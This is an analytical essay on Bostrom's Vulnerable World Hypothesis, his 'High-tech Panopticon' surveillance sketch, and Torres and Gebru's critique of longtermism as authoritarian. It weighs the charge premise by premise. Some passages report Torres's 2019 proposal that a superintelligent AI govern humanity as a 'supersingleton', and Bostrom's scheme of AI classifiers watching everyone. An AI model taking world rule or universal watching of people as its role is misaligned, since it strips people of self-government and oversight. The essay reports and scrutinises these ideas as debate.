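# Torres and Gebru on Nick Bostrom and Global Surveillance

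## What Bostrom wrote about surveillance and preventive policing

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity might one day invent something so destructive and easy to use that only near-total surveillance and much stronger global governance could preserve civilization. From 2021 the philosopher Émile P. Torres, later joined by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, criticized both Bostrom and longtermism, the movement he helped to found. They cited ideas like this one as a sign that longtermism is dangerous and authoritarian.

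Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority or, in strong versions, the overriding one. Its adherents reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and that some present choices could affect all of them. Many of them therefore focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A world dictatorship that never ended could count as an existential catastrophe, but a plague from which humanity recovered would not, however terrible it was.

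Bostrom did much to shape this way of thinking. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, wrote about existential risk from 2002, and reached a wide audience with his book on the dangers of advanced AI, *Superintelligence*. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019.

### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to especially careful or wise technology policy. People also cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

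Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not warn colleagues off the subject without spreading the secret. President Roosevelt might close the physics departments, but some of the banned physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass, pay informants, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses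 and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, credits many earlier authors with the general idea behind the hypothesis, but knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's. He adds that nobody could have known in advance that building an atomic bomb would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

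The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world moves far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition, Bostrom's name for today's world order. He defines devastation as any event that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global GDP by more than half for over a decade. He sets this threshold well below extinction because he thinks that harm on this scale could already outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

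Three features define the semi-anarchic default condition:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something illegal that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
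- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, a sceptic about such scenarios, also notes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom does not claim our world is vulnerable.

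Even a small apocalyptic residual could be fatal. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. The United Nations (2019) put the world's population at 7.7 billion in the year of his paper, so one in a million comes to 7,700 people. Suppose each of them could destroy a city. According to the United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), the world has 12,000 cities, and 96 per cent of them have fewer than a million inhabitants. That leaves about 480 bigger ones. Even if nine attackers in ten failed, the other 770 would outnumber the big cities. If all 7,700 independently picked cities at random, they would hit nearly half of the 12,000, even with many choosing the same target. Cities hold 45 per cent of humanity, so if no one in the cities they hit survived, about 21 per cent of the world's people would die, which is above Bostrom's threshold.

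### Why partial measures fall short

Bostrom considers less drastic remedies before he turns to surveillance. Halting technology altogether would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He prefers selective restraint, such as discouraging research into laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. These measures gain time, but they do not solve the problem where a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage permanently.

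Changing what people want also does little against easy mass destruction. If a single attacker is enough, the apocalyptic residual has to shrink to zero. Bostrom suggests that halving it would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers a future technology would require. For example, if the residual is 7,700 and the required number could be anything from one upwards, with each order of magnitude equally likely, then halving the residual helps only when the required number falls between 3,850 and 7,700. This happens in log 2 / log 7,700 of the dangerous cases, or about 8 per cent.

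Bostrom argues that even certain punishment would not deter everyone in the "apocalyptic residual," his term for people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Censorship would at best be temporary, since other people can rediscover the information. Controls on materials are useless when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries.

The remaining option is what Bostrom calls preventive policing, in which states would monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He does not ask for it against every kind of harm. A state would have to stop every offence in advance if each one would destroy a city, but it can tolerate missing a few polluters and hold the rest to account afterwards, because pollution does its damage slowly.

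Domestic policing does not restrain states, so Bostrom also considers global governance. During the Cold War, missile submarines that an enemy could not find assured each superpower that it could retaliate, which removed most of the benefit of striking first. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Each government would then have reason to attack before the other did, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Even perfect policing within a country would not remove its government's incentive to strike first. In his view, the reliable solution is a global authority that can order the weapons dismantled and send inspectors to make sure that nobody rebuilds them. Such an authority could also stop states from leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others.

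Some dangers call for both preventive policing and global governance. If one person with an engineered pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy, would put every other country at risk. Bostrom concludes that the two measures together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, but that neither would alone.

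### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches what very intensive surveillance might look like under the title "High-tech Panopticon". (The Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate.) Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and audio to the cloud, and AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates day and night.

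In Bostrom's scenario, a "freedom officer" watches and listens through a tag that a person wears. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who persist in a prohibited activity after repeated warnings face arrest or another penalty. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

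In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the Orwellian-sounding name is intentional, as a reminder of "the full range of ways in which such a system could be applied". In other notes he suggests variations in which glasses could replace the necklace, or the software could send an anonymized feed to 100 random citizens and alert the authorities if at least ten of them thought it worth a closer look. A partial version would put tags only on people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern".

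Bostrom expects global surveillance to become affordable. He calculates that if monitoring one person cost around $140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on how GDP is measured. Monitoring 7.7 billion people would cost about $1.08 trillion a year. That is 1.2 per cent of world GDP in 2019 at market exchange rates, which FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2024), a data table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts at $87.9 trillion. It is 0.8 per cent of the $133 trillion given in the World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019*, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom does not state which measure he used. At market exchange rates, the cost would have to fall to about $114 a person for his figure to hold. He adds that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, even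 without counting the catastrophes it prevented, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

Bostrom thinks societies might drift into something close to total surveillance because each step is convenient, or a visible threat might frighten governments into building it quickly. He predicts that if a few major cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support even a policy of locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

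### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance network after a black ball comes into view. Construction would take many years, and winning political support would take more, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He imagines a biology laboratory that publishes a result in *Science*, and a blogger who explains a week later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Treaties are also slow. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

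One compromise would be to develop the capability in advance and leave most of it unused. Bostrom concedes that a later ruler could switch on the standby system and abuse it, a danger he calls turnkey totalitarianism. He quotes a 2013 warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about compulsory home cameras that the police may activate only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to anyone who later wanted to misuse them.

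Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for the task, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks cryptography and machine learning might make such a system effective and "somewhat resistant" to abuse. He leaves open how likely this is in practice, and in a footnote he mentions hidden design flaws and the chance that other governments would copy the system without its democratic checks. Still, he argues that a well-meant project started in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a worse one from being started during a crisis. He adds that even if the project raised that risk somewhat, the protection might still be worth it.

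Bostrom says little about the drawbacks because, he says, they are already well known, and he asks readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. He does warn that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, leave unpopular minorities nowhere to hide and make everyone more guarded. He adds that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. In practice, he suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of biological materials and equipment, though he warns that these would cover only some of the dangers.

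Bostrom concludes that his reflections give "a pro tanto reason to support strengthening surveillance capabilities and preventive policing systems", and to favour a form of global governance capable of decisive action. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something, but other reasons may outweigh it. He makes the strength of this one roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He expressly leaves open whether the world should, all things considered, build such a system.

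## How Torres and Gebru built the charge of authoritarianism

Before turning against Bostrom, Torres shared his worry about lone attackers and proposed a remedy at least as drastic as his. In *Superintelligence and the Future of Governance*, a chapter written as Phil Torres for an anthology on AI safety, Torres (2019) argued that new technologies were giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to do harm. Some scholars had suggested that states become a little "less liberal" and monitor their citizens on a large scale. Torres's objection was practical. The same technologies were weakening the state's ability to enforce its laws at all, so Torres doubted that states could make mass surveillance work. Torres saw only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton". Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making body at the top. Torres wanted that body to be a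 friendly superintelligence, an AI more capable than any human, governing under a "post-singularity social contract".

Torres took up Bostrom's paper directly in *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, October 2019). "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for a world in which very few people can kill very many. Torres borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people program ten million tiny armed drones and release them on New York. If a tenth of the drones found a target, the three would have killed a million people. Thomas Hobbes held that people give up some freedom to the state in return for protection. Torres argued that states can no longer keep their side of this bargain if anyone anywhere can attack anyone else.

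Torres wrote that Bostrom saw universal, invasive surveillance as "the only way to defend against a global catastrophe", a much stronger claim than Bostrom's own conclusion. Torres agreed that the High-tech Panopticon sounded dystopian and noted that corrupt officials or hackers could abuse it, but wrote that it "may still be a better option" than one catastrophe after another. Torres then suggested letting a fair-minded superintelligent algorithm govern, so that people need not worry constantly about misuse of their data. Torres called this proposal "fantastical" and asked whether anyone had a better one.

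The *Philosophical Disquisitions* podcast episode *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* covers similar topics. Its running order includes a segment called "Making the case for mass surveillance", then one on false positives and "dystopian governance", and then one on the case for rule by a benevolent superintelligence.

Torres told Midlane (2025), in an interview published as *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that they first criticized longtermism publicly at the end of 2019. That was at most a couple of months after the Nautilus article. Torres had spent three or four months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had left feeling that something was wrong.

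Torres's earlier position is no argument against the later one, since people are entitled to change their minds. But the Nautilus article still matters to the later charge, because in it, fear of repeated attacks on ordinary people was enough for Torres to tolerate the Panopticon. Torres didn't mention trillions of future people or humanity's cosmic potential.

### The writings of 2021

Torres set out the new view in a short book published online in early 2021, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* The title comes from Bostrom's remark that even the worst catastrophes so far, including the world wars, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres argued that longtermism has "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". In a discussion of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, Torres named the target as "Bostromism", the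 linked moral claims in Bostrom's work. They said its two main ingredients are total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximize total well-being across everyone who will ever live) and transhumanism (the hope of using technology to move beyond human biology).

The book also criticized the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, reports that Torres argued against the "turnkey totalitarianism" explored in Bostrom's paper and implied that longtermists are committed to such a policy. In Belfield's summary, the phrase means mass surveillance itself, but Bostrom uses it for the danger that such surveillance could later be abused. A reader who saw the phrase only in this debate could easily think that Bostrom had proposed totalitarianism under that name.

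In July Torres published a shorter version for general readers, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, in Current Affairs. Most of it concerns climate change and global poverty. Torres argued that if what matters most is whether humanity eventually fills the universe with happy people, a disaster that kills millions but leaves civilization able to recover will look minor. Near the end, Torres asks whether any means would be off-limits to someone who believed that so much was at stake, grants that some longtermists have recently suggested constraints, and then says that others, like Bostrom, have argued that "preemptive violence and even a global surveillance system should remain options" for realizing humanity's potential. The essay makes this point in one sentence and does not name Bostrom's paper. Torres predicts genocide if politicians take such ideas to heart,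 but the essay doesn't use the word "authoritarian".

Torres also complains about how the movement treats its critics, which bears on the charge of authoritarianism. Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists after Torres self-published a short critique. Torres also relays a story from Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, who said that he criticized an idea in a Facebook group and that someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism then phoned to tell him not to question the movement. Torres argues that people who think the whole future depends on their mission will have little patience with anyone in the way. These are allegations about conduct, and they would need their own evidence regardless of Bostrom's views on surveillance.

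*Against Longtermism*, the best-known essay of the series, appeared in the magazine Aeon in October. Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" and argued that putting the fulfilment of humanity's potential above everything else makes it more likely that actual people will come to harm.

Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, published a rebuttal, and Torres answered it almost line by line in *A Harmful Idea*. There Torres explained more fully than in the Current Affairs essay how the parts of the charge fit together. Torres warned readers that they might be horrified by one text's "apparent endorsement of mass global, invasive surveillance", and wrote that anyone who took the longtermism of Bostrom and others seriously could be led to nuclear first strikes and to "a global invasive surveillance system". Balwit objected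 that Bostrom was often exploring the implications of an ethical theory he does not hold. Torres replied that they were criticizing the view he articulates, whatever he personally believes. Torres also argued that critics should not excuse these papers as academic exercises, because researchers on existential risk set out to change the world and some of their prescriptions had already reached people as powerful as Elon Musk.

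The July 2021 description, that Bostrom thought surveillance "should remain" an option, is close to the pro tanto conclusion of the 2019 paper. The reply to Balwit goes further by referring to his endorsement of surveillance, although the word "apparent" softens the claim.

### Where "preemptive violence" comes from

Torres's phrase "preemptive violence" likely draws on *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), in which Bostrom advises states to "retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". Bostrom's own terms are "force" and "preemptive strike".

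Bostrom illustrates his point with a scenario about nanotechnology. A leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can construct a wide range of objects atom by atom. Tiny self-copying robots that could destroy the biosphere are much easier to make than any reliable defence against them. Designs for such robots may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers. He says somebody would eventually release one of the robots. He hopes that most countries would agree to limit the use of assemblers, under a thorough monitoring programme, until defences were ready. A coalition would try to persuade any country that refused, and if persuasion failed it would have to threaten or use force.

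Bostrom writes that a strike on a sovereign nation is "not a move to be taken lightly", but that in this extreme case it is "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". He would treat the mere decision to go ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression. The attack should be no greater than necessary, and the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame for their leaders' actions.

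Torres's paraphrase is fair on the main point. A military strike is violence, and saying it should remain an option is close to recommending readiness to use it as a last resort. If anything, Bostrom is firmer than the paraphrase suggests, since in his scenario the strike is a duty. But the paraphrase omits how much has to go wrong before the strike.

It also changes the purpose of the strike. Bostrom justifies it by "the necessity to prevent the destruction of humankind", which would kill everyone now alive. In Current Affairs the purpose becomes realizing "our potential", and in the reply to Balwit it is "to ensure that we create a posthuman civilization". Torres has some basis for this, because Bostrom also counts a permanent halt in technological development as an existential disaster. But the assembler scenario doesn't depend on that, and someone who cared only about the present generation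 could accept the argument.

The 2002 paper also contains a passage on surveillance that Torres could have used in Current Affairs but did not. Bostrom lists surveillance, along with information technology and the enhancement of human intelligence, among technologies that could reduce many different risks, partly because they make necessary regulation easier to enforce. He sees a "strong prima facie case" for "pursuing these technologies as vigorously as possible". A prima facie case may fail on closer inspection, so this is not a final verdict either, but it is less guarded than the conclusion he published 17 years later and does not depend on a hypothesis about black balls. In the next paragraph he recommends peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies to prosper.

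### What Gebru and Torres argued together

Gebru, a former Google researcher, joined the argument with a paper in the journal First Monday in April 2024, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. (DAIR is the research institute that she founded.) The acronym, which according to DAIR she and Torres coined in 2023, covers seven movements that they treat as one bundle:

- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, a libertarian and strongly pro-technology movement that Torres describes as the first organized form of modern transhumanism.
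- Singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligent AI will bring about a break in human history.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form adds the ambition to re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism, a largely online movement devoted to better reasoning.
- Effective Altruism, whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good with the money and time they have.
- Longtermism.

The paper is about the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of this effort are rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. As a result, they say, racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI, whose systems harm marginalized groups and "centralize power". They also argue that talk of "safety" and of benefiting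 humanity helps the builders evade accountability. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work instead on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

Torres made the argument from surveillance in 2021, in essays that Gebru did not co-write. The paper they wrote together makes a case about eugenics and AGI that does not depend on surveillance or on what Bostrom wrote about preventive policing. In its abstract, the power that worries them comes from AI systems. People who attribute the surveillance argument to both Torres and Gebru are combining two criticisms that share a target but rest on different evidence.

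Torres's later writing for a general audience also leans towards the themes of the joint paper. Sirius's *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* quotes a Truthdig article in which Torres describes a "techno-utopian" vision of immortality, radical abundance and trillions of people spread among the stars, with superintelligent AGI as the most direct way to get there. In the 2025 interview with Midlane, Torres criticizes Bostrom for listing "dysgenic pressures" (the idea that less intelligent people might have more children and so lower humanity's average intelligence) among the existential risks. Torres doesn't discuss Bostrom and surveillance in the interview, and surveillance comes up only in Midlane's introduction, which is about technology companies collecting data. One interview is weak evidence of a change in emphasis, but it is consistent with the other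 evidence.

### The argument in four premises

Torres makes the claims behind the charge of authoritarianism in several different places. Put together, they come to this:

1. Bostrom favours mass surveillance, or at least keeps it open as an option.
2. He does so in order to protect humanity's long-term potential.
3. Longtermists value that potential so highly that protecting it overrides ordinary rights.
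4. Bostrom's view is representative of longtermism.

Therefore, longtermism tends toward authoritarianism.

Torres relies on the 2019 paper and the 2002 remarks for the first two premises. To support the fourth, Torres calls Bostrom "the Father of Longtermism", says that his ideas have hugely influenced today's leading longtermists, and finds the same outlook in recent work by the philosophers Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill.

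The third premise has to do the most work, and the case for it starts from arithmetic. In a 2021 paper that Torres quotes in Current Affairs, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that there are "only" 10^14 lives to come, or 100 trillion. They then consider a cut in the near-term risk of extinction of one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in 100 million. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of lives saved:

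10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6

A change in extinction risk too small for anyone to notice is therefore worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres asks readers to imagine the two philosophers facing two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that changes the odds of extinction by this tiny amount. Torres says the philosophers' view would require them to flip a coin.

Applying Greaves and MacAskill's calculation to surveillance, which their example does not discuss, shows why it alarms Torres. If the High-tech Panopticon lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the same method, which gives no weight to the right to privacy, would value it at a trillion (10^12) lives, about 130 times the world's population in 2019. If a tyrant later took over the system and killed a billion people, the benefit would still outweigh the deaths by a thousand to one.

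Torres's favourite illustration is more violent. It comes from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, and concerns whether to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons because there is around a one-in-a-million chance that someone there will cause human extinction. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low estimate of 10^14 future lives, removing that risk is worth 100 million lives. Germany has about 84 million people, so the calculation favours the attack.

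These calculations lead to authoritarian or murderous conclusions only if one also assumes that the total is all that counts. A person can accept every number above and still believe that some ways of treating people are wrong, whatever the expected benefit. Torres gets the assumption from total utilitarianism, which they regard as integral to the longtermism that descends from Bostrom.

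## Whether the charge holds, premise by premise

### Does Bostrom favour mass surveillance?

Bostrom writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He also limits his argument to favouring the ability to stop acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, such as blowing up a city. It favours wider powers only where they help to create that ability, so it doesn't support a government spying on its political opponents.

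Bostrom said much the same in April 2019, months before the paper appeared in its final form. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell published *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* the week after his TED talk in Vancouver. Bostrom told the reporter that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what the world would need to withstand a black ball. He added that mass surveillance and global governance have "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

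Critics can quote the same paper against him. In its opening policy summary, Bostrom writes that a general ability to cope with easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios this would have to be in place before anyone invents the weapon. He admits that he says "almost nothing" about the downsides, and he suggests that a higher risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. In his engineered-pathogen example, he calls a country that refuses to monitor its citizens "a delinquent member of the international community".

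The most awkward passage for his defenders is about legitimacy. Bostrom writes that the world need not be able to protect itself by "only fully legitimate means". As far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would suffice for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in a dire emergency. The context softens this a little, because he is working out what follows from the hypothesis alone and grants that legitimacy may be attractive for other reasons. He then closes by advising people who can influence policing or global governance to consider that "fundamental changes in those domains may be the only way" to get general protection.

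Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers on existential risk, objected to this side of Bostrom's paper in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk might increase harm, and warned of the dangers of taking exceptional actions to prevent catastrophes. They described Bostrom as arguing for "the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". Cremer announced *Democratising Risk* at the end of 2021 in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. A commenter there called the description of Bostrom misleading, because he was saying what might be necessary if the hypothesis were true and was not proposing it for our world.

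Cremer replied that it doesn't matter whether Bostrom is speculating. What matters in a debate about justifying extreme actions, she wrote, is how readers perceive his work and who those readers are. He had published in a policy journal, and he had ended an article for general readers with the same advice to influential people. She added that turnkey totalitarianism was the centrepiece of his TED interview and of his conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, and that he had not presented it there as one hypothetical answer to a thought experiment. The commenter still thought that a fair critic would have mentioned the hedging and then argued that Bostrom underrates the risks. Someone else wrote that a text can be bold analytic philosophy or cautious guidance for policy, but not both at once, and that six sentences on the drawbacks were far too few for the second. (Torres had worked with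 Kemp on an early draft of the paper, but Cremer said that it was completely different by the time reviewers saw it.)

In her reply, Cremer shifts from what Bostrom favours to what his writing may encourage, and she has a point about the second. Before the journal version came out, another forum commenter had warned that the High-tech Panopticon seemed "destined to be picked up and reported" as a policy recommendation, and had suggested making the passage drier. Cherwell did report it that way, stating that Bostrom argued for mass surveillance and suggested fitting everyone with a freedom tag, although it also printed his denial.

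Bostrom ties the strength of his reason to the probability of the hypothesis, so someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance already has about a fifth of the full reason to support these measures. That reason is relevant to policy now, because the system might have to be in place before any danger is visible. His defenders therefore go too far if they treat the argument as purely hypothetical.

The text therefore supports a weak form of the first premise. Bostrom thinks there is some reason to build up the capacity for mass surveillance, and he leaves open the option of using it. Torres's "apparent endorsement" is too strong, because Bostrom never says that the reasons in favour outweigh the reasons against.

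### Does the argument depend on the far future?

Torres holds that Bostrom wants surveillance for the sake of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom could have written the paper that way, and he mentions a version of the hypothesis in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. But he sets it aside for a lower threshold of devastation, either the deaths of 15 per cent of the world's people or a halving of world GDP. In 2019, 15 per cent was about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. On the economic threshold, he notes that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less during the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

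A person can want to prevent disasters of this size without caring about anyone born after the year 3000. Bostrom expects even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept far more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Torres had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 based on security concerns alone.

Longtermist values do enter at an earlier step. Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology partly because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cared less about what humanity might become could prefer the halt to the Panopticon, and Torres seems to lean that way. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, quotes Torres's call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan objects that for most of history only half of all children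 lived to 15, and that technology and economic growth changed this. Brennan also sees no way to enforce even the AI research moratorium Torres supports without threatening some form of military intervention. A worldwide halt to invention would be even harder to enforce, because someone would have to monitor laboratories and workshops everywhere, so dropping the longtermist premise doesn't clearly avoid surveillance.

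The second premise is at best incomplete. Given his other work, Bostrom may well have taken up the subject out of concern for the long-term future, but his published argument mostly does not depend on that concern.

### Would longtermists override ordinary rights?

Longtermist values could still make the case for surveillance harder to outweigh. Suppose that N people will live in the future if all goes well. Surveillance lowers the probability of extinction by p, but it raises the probability of a permanent world dictatorship by q, and such a dictatorship would destroy a fraction f of the future's value. If only totals count, surveillance gains pN and loses fqN, so it comes out ahead when

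p > f × q

N, the size of the future, cancels out, so a vast future does not by itself favour the Panopticon. Suppose surveillance cuts the risk of extinction by one in 1,000 but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship, which is half as bad as extinction, by three in 1,000. Surveillance then does more expected harm than good.

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, harms that eventually end count for much less than permanent ones. Even a tyrant who killed a billion people before falling would cancel only a small part of such a benefit, and a generation's loss of privacy would cancel almost none of it. Torres's worry is sound here, because a person who only adds up lives has good reason to fear permanent tyranny but much less reason to object to a temporary one.

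Belfield, in his *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, replies that longtermists don't have to rely on tiny probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six, and Belfield thinks the right policies might reduce it by 1 to 10 per cent. This answers the complaint that longtermists chase absurdly small chances. It doesn't protect rights, though, because a larger reduction in risk makes the total weigh even more heavily against them. That protection has to come from limits on what people may do for the sake of the total.

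Longtermists say they accept such limits. Belfield points out that longtermism doesn't have to rest on utilitarianism, and that Ord also connects it with virtue ethics and obligations to the past. He regards the charge that longtermists would have to commit mass murder as a standard objection to every form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. Balwit adds that longtermist organizations publish warnings against doing harm for good ends, and that longtermists take moral uncertainty seriously, so they are wary of extreme acts that only one ethical theory would justify.

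Brennan describes a less formal habit, which members of the movement call "getting off the crazy train". They follow an argument until it reaches a monstrous conclusion, and then they stop. Brennan defends this by arguing that human reason is fallible, so anyone who calculates that a genocide would save the world is far more likely to be mistaken than right. The same reasoning rules out the nuclear attack on Germany, which would also create new risks, such as a wider nuclear war.

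It is less clear that the habit would stop a Panopticon. Total surveillance can arrive in small, convenient steps, as Bostrom himself observes, and no single step need look monstrous. Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to get off the train, and that "everyone shifts uncomfortably" when the subject comes up. Balwit allows that it is an open question whether longtermism is more likely than other ideologies to lead to atrocities, though she sees no sign of it. Belfield asks whether longtermists would have to restrict liberty if anyone with a microwave could make a nuclear weapon, but answers only with general remarks about consequentialism.

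So the third premise is true of a longtermist who counts only totals. The people who answered Torres say longtermists need not think this way, but none of them states a limit that would clearly rule out mass surveillance.

### Does Bostrom speak for longtermism?

Belfield writes that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but he thinks newer versions of longtermism, most prominently Ord's, escape them. Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with its potential before making any large and irreversible choice, such as settling space. A permanent surveillance state would fit badly with that, because people under constant watch could hardly debate their future freely.

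On surveillance itself, Belfield thinks Bostrom is worried about the wrong actors. The main existential risks so far, from nuclear and biological weapons and climate change, have come largely from state militaries and big companies, and he expects the same of new biotechnology and advanced AI. He therefore thinks the benefits of monitoring every individual would be too small to justify the downsides. He does disagree with Bostrom here, but about facts. If some invention did put mass destruction within everyone's reach, weighing the same benefits and downsides might favour surveillance. A comment under his post that appears to be by Torres disputes another commenter's account of their dealings, but does not address this point.

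*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the deeper objection that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. States have caused the worst disasters in history. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. The essayist guesses that at least 15 per cent of humanity would strongly resent Bostrom's world state. Executing them all would count as a devastation by his definition. Such a state would also have reason to suppress inventions that threatened its rulers and to seek out dangerous ones for its own use. Bostrom allows that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons, and his Panopticon needs an AI that watches everyone on Earth.

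The essayist would rather speed up invention, on the assumption that every black ball has an antidote. In a simple model, an urn holds one black ball and its antidote. People who draw both together survive, but those who draw one at a time have a one-half chance of drawing the black ball first and dying. If each century of human life is worth 1, a stagnant civilization that lasts T centuries is worth T. Drawing one at a time is worth an average of ½ for each century the survivors would last, so even this riskier method beats stagnation if they would last more than 2T centuries. In this model, a vast future favours freedom over Bostrom's remedy. But the model excludes his hardest cases, in which a defence is much more difficult to develop than the weapon, or arrives too late.

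The essayist grants that Bostrom offers only a pro tanto reason, but still refers to "Bostrom's plan" and to police units that would "imprison or kill" suspects. Bostrom's scenario mentions arrests but no killing. This reading, by someone who knew about the hedging, supports Cremer's point about how people read the paper.

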